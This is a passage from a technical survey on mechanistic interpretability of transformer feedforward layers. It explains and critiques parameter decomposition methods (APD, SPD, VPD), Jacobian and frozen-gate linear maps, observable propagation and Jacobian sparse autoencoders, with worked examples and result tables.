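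Singular vectors on the residual stream side can still show which directions a feedforward matrix reads or writes most strongly, and in later layers their word lists often give a rough idea of the subject. Neurons are better suited to studying the computation between reading and writing, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. Millidge and Black set neurons aside because their word lists were mostly incoherent, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feedforward neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. A neuron may therefore be a usable unit of computation even if the word list from its output weights has no clear theme.

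## Can training find better rank-one pieces of the weights?

The singular value decomposition of a weight matrix doesn't depend on the inputs or the rest of the network, and because its pieces are perpendicular, there can't be more of them than the matrix's rank. Parameter decomposition instead uses training to split each weight matrix into a sum of simpler matrices, possibly more of them than the matrix's rank. These pieces must add up to the original weights, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input.

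The two-by-two matrix from the discussion of rank shows how the second condition can favor one split over another with the same sum. That matrix sends $(1,0)$ to $(4,3)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(0,-5)$. Suppose only one input coordinate is nonzero at a time. Each input then needs one piece if we split the matrix into its columns, but two if we split it into its singular components. For $(1,0)$, the singular components contribute $(2,4)$ and $(2,-1)$, which must be added to give $(4,3)$. If the inputs always lay along $(1,1)$ or $(1,-1)$ instead, the singular components would be the split that needs fewer pieces per input, because each would handle one kind of input alone.

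### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, a preprint from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each of its components $P_c$ is a full set of weights for the whole network, so a component can have any rank and can stretch over several layers. Training repeats three steps:

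1. Run the original network on an input and compute the gradient of its outputs with respect to the weights. From this, estimate how much the outputs depend on each component. This estimate is the component's attribution.
2. Add up only the $k$ components with the largest attributions, and run the network with that sum, $\kappa(x)$, as its weights.
3. Adjust all the components to reduce three losses.

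The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the original weights $\theta^*$ and $\sum_c P_c$. The minimality loss is the distance between the original network's output and the output under $\kappa(x)$. The simplicity loss adds up the singular values $\lambda$ of the active components' matrices, each raised to a power $p$ between 0 and 1. Because $p$ is below 1, this loss favours low-rank matrices. With $p=\tfrac12$, a matrix with one nonzero singular value, 4, adds 2 to the loss, while one with four singular values of 1 adds 4.

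APD has two weaknesses. It requires choosing $k$, the number of components an input uses, before the components are known. It also uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing a component. A gradient describes only small changes to the weights, so this estimate can be badly wrong, for example where a later function has saturated and its slope is close to zero.

### Causal importance and random masks

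Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, also a preprint, replaced both. Their method, SPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices,

$$W\approx\sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^{\top},$$

where $C$ can exceed the rank. For a 3,072 by 768 matrix, each of these subcomponents takes 3,840 numbers, while a component of full size takes 2.4 million.

SPD replaces attributions with a trained estimate of each subcomponent's causal importance, $g_c(x)$, between 0 and 1. If the importance is 0, removing all or part of the subcomponent on input $x$ doesn't change the network's output, while if it is 1, removing any of it does. A very small network for each subcomponent predicts $g_c(x)$ from a single number, the dot product of $v_c$ with the vector entering the matrix.

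SPD then multiplies every subcomponent by a random mask,

$$m_c=g_c(x)+\big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c,$$

with $r_c$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A subcomponent of importance 1 always stays at full strength, one of importance 0.95 keeps at least 95 per cent of its strength, and one of importance 0 can end up anywhere from fully on to fully off. The loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}+\beta_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}}+\beta_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{one}}+\beta_3\sum_c g_c(x)^p.$$

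The first term is the same as in APD. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}}$ is the difference between the original output and the output with every matrix masked, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{one}}$ is the same difference with one matrix masked at a time, which gives a less noisy training signal. The last term penalises importance. Without it, the importance networks could output 1 for everything and the masks would never remove anything.

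Random masking is a stricter test than removing all the unimportant pieces at once and checking that the output stays the same, because it also tries partial removals. Suppose that on some input one piece adds $v$ to the output and another adds $-v$. Removing both changes nothing, so the simpler test would pass both as unimportant. Under random masks $r_1$ and $r_2$, they contribute $(r_1-r_2)\,v$, whose squared length averages a sixth of $\|v\|^2$, and this error counts against treating both as unimportant.

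Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme case in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Each training input gets its own piece, which reproduces the network's output on that input and is labelled unimportant on all others. A leftover piece makes the sum correct. Removing all the unimportant pieces gives perfect outputs, but the decomposition is just a lookup table of the training data, much like the memorising unit in Olah's transcoder. Random masks turn many of the unimportant pieces partly back on, which makes the outputs wrong.

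### Networks with known answers

Researchers developed both methods on toy networks, where they know in advance what the pieces should be. The simplest network compresses 5 input features into 2 dimensions and reconstructs them, using one matrix and its transpose. Because few features are active at once, each column of the matrix matters only when its feature is present, so the correct decomposition has one piece per column. An SVD of the matrix could return at most two pieces. A larger version compresses 40 features into 10 dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues also inserted an identity matrix in the middle of each network.

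The table gives the average cosine similarity between each true column and the best-matching piece, and the ratio of the piece's length to the column's length. A perfect decomposition scores 1 on both.

| Toy network | APD, similarity | APD, length | SPD, similarity | SPD, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
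| 5 features, with identity | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, with identity | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD's pieces are too small in magnitude, probably because its simplicity loss penalises large singular values. SPD penalises importance but not magnitude. The two-dimensional identity matrix is a useful test because a method that only minimises the number of active pieces might keep splitting it into narrower ones. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for this matrix and used two, the fewest that can add up to a matrix of rank 2.

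A second toy network is closer to a feedforward layer. It has 50 ReLU neurons but must compute $y_i=x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for 100 inputs, so it spreads each function over several neurons. Both methods split the input matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ into 100 pieces, one per function. SPD's pieces use the neurons in almost the same proportions as the original network.

APD and SPD give different results for the output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$. APD found about 100 pieces, one per function. SPD found 50 that are active together whatever the input, which amounts to a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and attribute the APD result to a poor choice of $k$. But they also say they had considered both answers possible beforehand, so the experiment doesn't test the methods against a known answer for this matrix. With the importance penalty $\beta_3$ set too high, SPD also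 splits $W_{\text{out}}$ into roughly one piece per function, but the reconstruction error rises too, which is a reason to reject that setting. The original code let the masks go slightly below zero, and the 2026 paper by Bushnaq and colleagues reports that the extra splitting mostly disappears when this is prevented.

SPD also worked when the neurons were divided among two or three layers, although the results varied with the random seed. APD had struggled with more than two layers.

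### A small language model in 10,000 pieces

The 2026 paper, a technical report from the company Goodfire and the research programme MATS, applies VPD, a successor to SPD, to a whole language model. Other researchers had already applied SPD to one layer of GPT-2 small. The model in the 2026 paper has only four blocks and 67 million parameters, but its feedforward layers are the same size as GPT-2 small's and also use GELU. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text.

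VPD's main change is to search for the worst masks as well as sampling random ones. The worst masks can cause much larger errors. Suppose 10,000 unimportant pieces each add $\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ to some output, in equal numbers, so that they cancel. Random masks leave an error of about $29\,\varepsilon$, while keeping every positive piece and removing every negative one leaves an error of $5{,}000\,\varepsilon$. VPD finds damaging masks by gradient ascent, within the same limits that the importances set for random masks.

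VPD also has an explicit remainder for each matrix, which is the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. The remainder always has an importance of 0, and a separate loss term keeps it small. A fifth loss term penalizes subcomponents that are active on many inputs.

The decomposition covers 24 matrices and uses about 10,000 of its 38,912 available subcomponents, with an average of 205 active at each token position. An SVD would give more pieces, with 18,432 singular directions if all 24 matrices have full rank. The feedforward layer in block 1 uses only 462 subcomponents across its two matrices, whose ranks can add up to 1,536. The method allows more pieces than the rank, but the decomposition of this model uses fewer overall, so any gain over the SVD comes mainly from dropping perpendicularity and fitting the pieces to the data.

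Keeping only the active pieces makes the model's predictions substantially worse. The table gives the prediction error with the remainder left out, and the rise in perplexity calculated from that error. The last column gives the fraction of the original training run that the model had completed when its own error was at this level.

| Pieces in use | Error | Perplexity | Training equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
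| Original model | 2.71 | | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | +1% | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | +14% | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | +26% | 12% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | +32% | 9% |

Removing more of the unimportant pieces makes the model worse, so together they still contribute to its performance. These figures cover all four blocks, including attention, so they aren't comparable with the earlier results from replacing single feedforward layers.

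The search for bad masks gives a less favourable result. After 20 steps, the masked model's predictions diverged from the original's by 0.83 nats on average. The divergence rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. A uniform prediction over the 50,277-token vocabulary would give a divergence of at most 10.8. The worst masks therefore make the model assign high probability to wrong tokens, even though they remove only pieces that VPD labels unimportant.

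Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness is too strict a requirement, because an adversary can exploit harmless noise in unused parts of a network, as in the calculation above. To limit this, they made the adversary use the same masks for all 128 texts in a batch. By their own reasoning, masks that do damage across many texts are more likely to reveal systematic faults than noise, so their reply doesn't fully explain the result. They agree that the decomposition should be more robust than it is.

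### What the feedforward pieces do

Many of the subcomponents are active on recognisable kinds of text. Six in the output matrix of the feedforward layer in block 2 are active mainly on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, and rarely on colons elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the write direction of one of these six with a direction that raises the score of the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

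This is good evidence that the piece's read direction picks out emoticons. But ordinary fine-tuning of a small low-rank update on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects than the manual edit, by both measures used. An update trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit on nearby tokens but more elsewhere. The researchers say they chose the task because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons.

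In another example, the text opens an angle bracket and then lists "u" and "v", and the model gives the closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one subcomponent from the feedforward output matrix in block 3 lowers this to 0.158, removing one in block 2 lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. Much of the lost probability goes to other closing marks, so these two subcomponents seem to help select the kind of bracket, while the information that a bracket is open seems to come from elsewhere.

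For the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for the fewest subcomponents that would still produce "her", without testing other masks, and found six, four of them in feedforward layers. Two in block 0 respond to "princess", and attention then carries the information forward. Two in block 2 respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

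Those six pieces are enough to produce the word, but they don't include the pieces that suppress competing predictions. When the masks for the remaining pieces are chosen to do damage, the probability falls below 0.0005. A search that included such masks kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability then fell only to 0.443. One of the six is also hard to label because it is active on female names and on a range of unrelated text, some of it scientific. In their announcement, carried by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the researchers say their work casts some doubt on the faithfulness of the subnetworks that most other methods find.

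### Settings and cost

APD found the right answer only within a narrow range of settings. SPD is less sensitive to its importance penalty than APD is to $k$, but the penalty still has to be chosen, and a real model has no known answer to check the choice against. The best response so far is a stability test in which Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the language model with between half and four times the usual number of available subcomponents. Each decomposition used 6,500 to 7,000 of them, counting those active at least once per million tokens, whereas transcoders used nearly all the units they had. This shows that the number of available subcomponents matters little, but the test doesn't cover the weights of the five loss terms.

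SPD removed APD's worst problem, which was that every component took as much memory as the whole network. But while SPD used a tiny network to predict the importance of each subcomponent, VPD uses one transformer that reads the hidden vectors from every layer. Based on the dimensions in the paper, this transformer has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The largest model decomposed in full has 67 million parameters, so it remains to be shown that the approach is "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about", as the announcement claims.

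### When a mechanism isn't rank one

Some mechanisms need more than one rank-one piece. The identity matrix in the toy network is one operation, but SPD has to represent it as two subcomponents that are always active together. Any two that add up to the identity would work, so their individual directions are arbitrary, like those of singular vectors with equal singular values. The usual response is to group subcomponents that are active on the same inputs. VPD can do this, but Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used it because most single subcomponents already seemed interpretable. Training also masks subcomponents separately even if they are later grouped, which is a stricter test than masking the group as a whole.

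A rank-one piece can also contain too much. If two mechanisms read different directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ but write the same direction $u$, then

$$u v_1^{\top}+u v_2^{\top}=u\,(v_1+v_2)^{\top},$$

and the sum is still rank one. The importance penalty can't separate them if they are never active together, because either way one piece is active at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in language models: some subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input was positive or negative.

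VPD's fifth loss term addresses the problem. For a subcomponent that is fully important on $n$ tokens, the term is proportional to $n\log_2(1+n)$. It comes to about 21,900 units for one subcomponent needed on 2,000 tokens, but about 19,900 in total for two needed on 1,000 each, so splitting reduces this term. The researchers don't claim that this is the best measure of simplicity.

### The shortest description of what?

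Braun and colleagues justify the approach by the minimum description length principle, under which the best description of the data is the shortest accurate one. They argue that a list of neurons also describes a layer accurately but is longer than necessary. This argument is harder to apply to feedforward layers, because the weights are only part of the computation. VPD gives short lists of the weights that matter on each input, but it doesn't describe how the pieces of $W_{\text{in}}$ combine in the activation function to produce the patterns that the pieces of $W_{\text{out}}$ act on.

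The same gap separates the singular vectors of the two matrices. Parameter decomposition narrows it because the training loss depends on each piece's effect on the final output, after the activation function. But the method still produces two separate lists of pieces, one for each side of the neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues connect the lists with gradients, which are accurate only near one input, and they acknowledge that a short description of the weights in use is a proxy for a short description of the computation. Their preliminary measurements suggest that the pieces interact at the neurons more simply than they might have, though they consider this evidence far from conclusive.

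## What does the linear map at a single input show?

The gradients that connect VPD's two lists of pieces turn a feedforward layer into a matrix at each input. One can decompose this matrix, translate its directions into words, or multiply it by the matrices of other layers. But other methods also turn the layer into a matrix, and the choice of method affects what one can learn from the matrix.

### Two matrices at the same input

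To find the Jacobian of an ungated layer, let $z=W_{\text{in}}x+b$ be the vector of preactivations. Changing the input by a small vector $\delta$ changes $z$ by $W_{\text{in}}\delta$. Each neuron multiplies its part of that change by the slope of $s$ at its own preactivation, and $W_{\text{out}}$ carries the result to the output. Therefore

$$J(x)=W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(s'(z)\big)\,W_{\text{in}}.$$

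In a gated layer, both factors depend on the input. With $p=W_{\text{gate}}x$ and $q=W_{\text{up}}x$, neuron $i$ has the value $\mathrm{SiLU}(p_i)\,q_i$, and the product rule gives

$$J(x)=W_{\text{down}}\Big[\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}'(p)\odot q\big)\,W_{\text{gate}}+\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(p)\big)\,W_{\text{up}}\Big].$$

For the bilinear layer, replace $\mathrm{SiLU}(p)$ with $p$ and its slope with 1.

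The frozen-gate map $F(x)$ of an ungated layer is $W_{\text{out}}G(x)W_{\text{in}}$, with $s(z_i)/z_i$ on the diagonal of $G(x)$. In a gated layer, one usually freezes $\mathrm{SiLU}(p)$, which leaves only the second half of the Jacobian:

$$F(x)=W_{\text{down}}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(p)\big)\,W_{\text{up}}.$$

Multiplying this matrix by $x$ gives $W_{\text{down}}(\mathrm{SiLU}(p)\odot q)$, which is exactly the layer's output. In an ungated layer, the map omits the offset terms, $W_{\text{out}}G(x)\,b+c$, so it gives the exact output if there are no offsets. For example, if a SiLU neuron has a preactivation of 2, with 1 from the input and 1 from the offset, the frozen-gate map accounts for only half of the neuron's output.

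A single SiLU neuron without an offset shows the difference between the two matrices. At a preactivation of 2, it outputs 1.762. The frozen slope is $1.762/2=0.881$, while the derivative is 1.091. Multiplying the frozen slope by 2 recovers the output, but multiplying the derivative by 2 gives 2.182. If the preactivation rises to 2.1, the output rises by 0.109, as the derivative predicts, while the frozen slope predicts 0.088. At −2, the frozen slope is 0.119, which has the wrong sign for predicting changes in the output. The derivative is −0.091 because SiLU falls slightly as its input rises towards −1.28.

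If $g(z)=s(z)/z$, then $s'(z)=g(z)+z\,g'(z)$, and freezing drops the last term, which for ReLU vanishes everywhere except at zero.

### Carrying a direction back through the layer

The Jacobian can help find the residual stream direction that matters for a particular choice of words. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) call any weighted sum of token scores an observable, for example the score of "she" minus the score of "he". The vector $n$ holds the weights. If the model were a single matrix $W$, the observable for an input $x$ would be $n\cdot Wx=(W^{\top}n)\cdot x$, which is the dot product of $W^{\top}n$ with the input. The direction to look for would therefore be $W^{\top}n$.

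Their method, observable propagation, repeats this step backwards through the model, starting from the unembedding. It holds attention patterns fixed and replaces each feedforward layer with its first-order approximation at a chosen input $x_0$. A direction $y$ on the output side of the layer then becomes

$$J(x_0)^{\top}y=W_{\text{in}}^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(s'(z_0)\big)\,W_{\text{out}}^{\top}\,y$$

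on the input side, where $z_0$ holds the preactivations at $x_0$. Dunefsky and Cohan call the result a feature vector. Computing it takes the weights and one or two example inputs, but no labelled data.

They tested the method on the 24-layer GPT-Neo-1.3B and compared it with directions they trained by regression on the model's activations. For pronouns and political parties, the score is the squared correlation between the dot product and the model's output. For programming languages, it is the chance of ranking a random pair of C and Python snippets correctly.

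| Task | Observable propagation | Trained regression | Training data for the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She" or "he" after a name | 0.945 | 0.945 | 60 prompts |
| Democrat or Republican | 0.427 | 0.295 | 60 prompts |
| C or Python | 0.9974 | 0.9971 | 50 snippets |

The method matches regressions that needed dozens of examples. The result for parties is less clear, because the regression's score comes from the 20 politicians left out of training, while the method's score comes from all 80. More importantly, the comparison doesn't test the approximation of feedforward layers, because all three of these feature vectors come from paths that pass only through attention heads. With the attention patterns fixed, those paths are linear apart from normalisation, and skipping normalisation barely changed the vectors' directions (cosine similarity of at least 0.998).

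The closest test concerns gender bias. The observable is the total score of "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary" minus that of "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor", and the relevant paths run through several later feedforward layers. On 600 prompts that differed in name and wording, the dot product with the feature vector had a squared correlation of 0.88 with the model's output. The vector's cosine similarity with the vector for "she" and "he" was 0.966, and Dunefsky and Cohan conclude from this that the model uses the same gender feature for pronouns and occupations.

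This is good evidence that the vector tracks gender. It is weaker evidence that the linearised feedforward layers were accurate, because any direction that separated the traditionally male half of the names from the traditionally female half would have correlated well with the output. The cosine similarity may also come from the two attention heads that both vectors pass back through. If one singular direction dominates in those heads, even unrelated observables would produce similar vectors. Carrying an unrelated observable back through the same heads would test this.

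First-order approximations fail when a layer saturates. For example, two neurons can compute the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, which is 0 below −1, rises to 2 between −1 and 1, and stays there. Its slope is zero at both −3 and 3, so the input would seem to have no effect if we looked only at the gradient at either point, but moving from −3 to 3 changes the output from 0 to 2.

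Dunefsky and Cohan deal with saturation through their choice of $x_0$. They take one input that makes the observable strongly negative and one that makes it strongly positive, then find a point on the line between them where the layer's contribution is zero. In the example, if we subtract 1 so that the two ends have opposite signs, this point is 0, where the slope is 1. That slope has the right sign but is three times the average slope between −3 and 3. The method may therefore find the right direction but give the wrong effect size. Also, $x_0$ need not be a vector that any text produces.

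### A whole model as one matrix per token

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a paper in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, applied the frozen-gate map to entire models. Besides the gates in the feedforward layers, Golden froze the attention patterns and the divisor in each normalisation. Everything that remains is linear, so the final vector, from which the model predicts the next token, is a sum with one matrix for each input token:

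$$y=\sum_i F_i(x)\,x_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and each $F_i$ depends on the whole input. On models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 14 billion parameters, the sum matched the model's output with a relative error below $10^{-13}$, which is close to the limit of the computer's numerical precision. The ordinary Jacobian did not come close to reproducing the output, as expected from the single SiLU neuron.

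Golden then decomposed these matrices and found that one singular direction accounts for most of each map at the first token. Golden measured this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Over 100 short phrases, the first token's stable rank averaged 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. A stable rank of 1.06 means the largest squared singular value makes up 94 per cent of the sum. Later tokens had higher stable ranks in Qwen than in Llama. Golden concludes that language models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces.

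Part of the low rank may come from multiplying many matrices together. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.25, while the product of ten copies has singular values 1,024 and 1 and a stable rank of about 1.000001. Golden's plots fit this explanation, since the stable rank of the map from the embeddings to each layer falls steadily with depth. Repeating the measurement on a model with random weights would show how much of the effect comes from training.

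For feedforward layers alone, the paper plots the stable rank but gives no values. The stable rank of the map from the embeddings to each feedforward layer's output falls with depth, apart from a slight rise at layer 3, but this map includes all the earlier layers. When Golden treated each transformer layer as a separate map, the stable rank had a large peak near the end of the model. The figures of 1.01 and 1.06 are for the whole model, so they don't imply that a single feedforward layer has low rank.

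The singular vectors often decode to relevant words. For the input "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The output directions decode to "most" and "first", and the input directions to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with tokens that have no clear connection to the text. In Qwen 3 14B, readable words appear only from about layer 25 and concern bridges, exits and highways. In early layers, both these singular vectors and those of the weights look meaningless when decoded through the unembedding.

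If one direction dominates, the leading output direction has to decode to likely next words. A nearly rank-one matrix sends almost every input to a multiple of the same vector, and the outputs of the tokens' matrices add up to the model's prediction. The first token's matrix also has the largest singular values. Finding the word "most" at the top of the list therefore mainly restates the prediction.

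The smaller directions are less constrained in this way. For "The fast car", their lists in Qwen 3 4B included several Chinese words for speed and motion, and Golden found related words in other languages for 38 of 100 phrases. Golden sees this as a sign that Qwen reasons with concepts shared across languages. The lists fit that idea, but they don't show that the model uses the Chinese words to make an English prediction.

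Golden also used the maps for steering, which means changing a model's output by editing its internal vectors. They computed the map to a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the token embeddings of a new prompt, and blended the result with that layer's usual output. They ran one trial on each of three models. Qwen 3 8B continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. In Llama 3.1 8B's output, the bridge appeared on a hike in the Grand Canyon, and in Gemma 3 12B's, the bridge became a Broadway show.

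Golden argues that this success validates that the map captures actual semantic representations. A simpler explanation is that a nearly rank-one map adds almost the same vector for any new prompt. In Llama, every prompt begins with the same marker token, so the map's output for that token is the same as in the original phrase. Adding the phrase's own middle-layer vector might work equally well, and comparing the two methods would show whether the map contributes anything.

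The maps aren't accurate in a neighbourhood of the input, although the paper's earlier title called language models "locally linear mappings". Golden states that the map would be extremely different a short distance away, but argues that this matters less for language models because their inputs are always token embeddings. However, replacing a word also changes the input, and the map from the original sentence can't be relied on to give the output for the new one.

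### What exact reconstruction proves

Infinitely many matrices send a given input to a given output. For a 768-dimensional layer, the condition $Mx=y$ is 768 equations in 589,824 unknown entries, which leaves 589,056 of them free. One solution is always

$$M=\frac{y\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2},$$

which has rank one. Computing it requires only the input and the output, so it contains nothing else about the layer, yet its reconstruction is exact and its output direction decodes to whatever $y$ decodes to.

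In an ungated layer without offsets, freezing the layer's own factors mostly removes this freedom. If each neuron keeps its read and write directions and the map is exact at every neuron, the frozen factor must be $s(z_i)/z_i$ (unless $z_i=0$). A gated neuron still leaves a choice, because it is a product of two factors that both depend on the input. Freezing $\mathrm{SiLU}(p_i)$ gives a map that reads the up direction. But $\mathrm{SiLU}(p_i)\,q_i$ also equals $\sigma(p_i)\,q_i\times p_i$, where $\sigma(p)=1/(1+e^{-p})$, so freezing $\sigma(p_i)\,q_i$ gives an equally exact map that reads the gate direction. Any average of the two maps is also exact.

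If a neuron's gate input is $x_1$ and its up-projection output is $x_2$, its value is $\mathrm{SiLU}(x_1)\,x_2$. The table below compares the maps at the input $(2,3)$. Its last two columns give the change in the neuron's value when one coordinate rises by 0.1.

| | Weights on $x_1$, $x_2$ | Value at (2, 3) | $x_1$ rises by 0.1 | $x_2$ rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neuron itself | | 5.285 | 0.328 | 0.176 |
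| Frozen, reading the up direction | 0, 1.762 | 5.285 | 0 | 0.176 |
| Frozen, reading the gate direction | 2.642, 0 | 5.285 | 0.264 | 0 |
| Built only from input and output | 0.813, 1.220 | 5.285 | 0.081 | 0.122 |
| Jacobian | 3.272, 1.762 | 11.829 | 0.327 | 0.176 |

Three maps reproduce the value exactly but give different results for which coordinate matters. The Jacobian matches both responses to within 0.001 but gives more than twice the correct value.

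Golden's word lists can omit the features that select which parts of the model act on a given input. Golden froze the gates and attention patterns, so the map excludes the input directions that determine them. For example, if a gate lets a neuron act only when the text is about bridges, the direction used to detect bridges won't appear as an input direction of that neuron's map.

An error of $10^{-13}$ is good evidence that the software works. It isn't evidence of learned structure, since the identity holds for any weights, and it doesn't show that the map explains the prediction. Showing that would take a test the map doesn't pass by construction. For example, we could test whether the map predicts how the output changes when the input is edited, whether it works on other inputs, or whether removing one of its components from the real model has the effect we would expect from that component's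 word list.

The Jacobian is the only matrix that correctly predicts the response to every sufficiently small change in the input, but how small the change must be has to be tested. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) checked this on whole transformer layers, which include attention as well as the feedforward part, and found an error of about 5 per cent for perturbations with a scale factor below 0.1.

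### Training features so that the Jacobian is sparse

Each entry of a Jacobian relates one input coordinate to one output coordinate, but individual coordinates in the residual stream are rarely meaningful. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced these coordinates with learned features. They trained one sparse autoencoder on a feedforward layer's input and another on its output, with a training objective that favored few strong connections between their features through the layer.

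Both autoencoders keep only the 32 strongest features at each token. Suppose input feature $j$ has the direction $d_j$ in the autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat x$ of the input, and the other autoencoder detects output feature $i$ with the direction $e_i$. By the chain rule, the connection between two active features is

$$J_{ij}=e_i^{\top}J(\hat x)\,d_j,$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat x)+\mathrm{MSE}(y,\hat y)+\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|,$$

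where MSE is the mean squared error, $y$ is the layer's output and $k=32$. With $\lambda=0$, this trains two ordinary sparse autoencoders.

With 32,000 features on each side, the full matrix would have about a billion entries per token. Only the $32\times32=1{,}024$ entries between active features matter, which makes the method practical. Training a pair on Pythia-70m took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary autoencoder, so the Jacobian term adds little to the time needed to train two autoencoders.

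Most of the results come from layer 15 of Pythia-410m. The penalty greatly reduced the number of large connections, while the autoencoders reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary ones. They also scored about the same on automated interpretability, where a language model describes each feature and then tries to recognise it in new text. The best value of $\lambda$ was about 0.5 for this model and 1 for Pythia-70m. Above these values, reconstruction worsened, almost entirely in the output-side autoencoder.

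Farnik and colleagues also repeated the training on a copy of the model with randomly re-initialised weights, a control that most work on single-input maps lacks. The Jacobians were sparser in the trained model, and the penalty made a bigger difference there. The researchers contrast this with an earlier finding that ordinary sparse autoencoders get similar automated interpretability scores on trained and random models. Sparse connections may therefore be better evidence of learned computation than readable features are. But Farnik and colleagues measured sparsity by counting entries above fixed thresholds, so the comparison assumes that the two models' Jacobians have a similar overall scale.

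A small derivative doesn't rule out a large effect from a large change, so Farnik and colleagues lowered one active input feature by 1 (the median strength is 2.5) and compared the change in an output feature with the Jacobian entry. The two were nearly the same size in 97.7 per cent of 10 million pairs, and the researchers conclude that the layer is mostly linear when written in terms of these features.

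The test supports the claim that a near-zero entry usually means a near-zero effect, which a sparse list of connections depends on. It is weaker evidence for the broader conclusion about linearity, because training makes most entries close to zero. The predicted effect for those pairs is near zero, so the overall percentage could hide a much lower success rate among the strong connections.

A change of 1 is also large for one feature but small for the whole input. If the 32 active features each had a strength of 2.5 and their direction vectors were perpendicular and of unit length, the input would have a length of $2.5\times\sqrt{32}\approx14$, and the change would be about 7 per cent of it. Changing one feature at a time can't reveal interactions between features. For example, the function $x_1x_2$ is linear in each input when the other is fixed, but not in both together. Comparing the effect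 of changing two features together with the sum of their separate effects would test for interactions.

The 1,024 entries cover only features already active at a token. They don't describe what would happen if a new feature switched on, as often happens when a word changes. The method also handles one ungated layer at a time. Farnik and colleagues expect it to extend fairly easily to gated layers, but the last table suggests that interactions may be more of a problem there, because each gated neuron multiplies two readings of the input.

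### Averaging Jacobians over many inputs

Averaging the Jacobian over many inputs again gives a single matrix. For Gaussian inputs, the average Jacobian of a feedforward layer is its best linear fit, but in 2026 researchers have mostly averaged the Jacobians of longer stretches of the model. The best-known example is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced that year. As *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes it, the method averages the derivative of a later layer's vector with respect to an earlier one, multiplies the earlier vector by this average, and uses the unembedding to turn the result into token scores. Some earlier methods instead fit a map to make the decoded words accurate.

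*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) objects that an average Jacobian may not behave like any of the Jacobians being averaged. Suppose a layer rotates half of its inputs by 60 degrees and the other half by −60 degrees. Each rotation preserves lengths, but their average halves the length of every vector without rotating it. The absolute-value layer with symmetric inputs is a more extreme case, because its average Jacobian is zero.

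How much this matters depends on what the Jacobian is used for. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) averages the Jacobian from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B to the final layer and uses the result to weight directions while training a sparse autoencoder, so that the autoencoder gives more capacity to features with more influence on later layers. The average only has to indicate which directions tend to matter, which is a much weaker requirement than describing the computation at one token.

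*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) comes closest to analyzing a single layer. It computed 1,000 Jacobians for each transformer block in models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families and averaged them. Each Jacobian is the identity plus the derivative of what the block adds, so the average includes a part that is the same for every input. The calculation also passes each token's vector through the block alone, without the other tokens that attention would normally use. This restriction wouldn't matter for a feedforward layer, which processes each token separately. Computing a feedforward layer's Jacobians without the identity, and measuring how much they vary around their mean, would show whether the mean approximates them well or whether the layer needs several different maps.

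## Can many small linear maps, each active on some inputs, replace the layer?

A collection of matrices, with only a few active for any one token, might describe a feedforward layer well even if one average matrix does not. Unlike the Jacobian or the frozen-gate map, these pieces stay the same across all text, so a researcher could study each one once and then only note which are active. The pieces tried so far range from single write directions to full-rank matrices.

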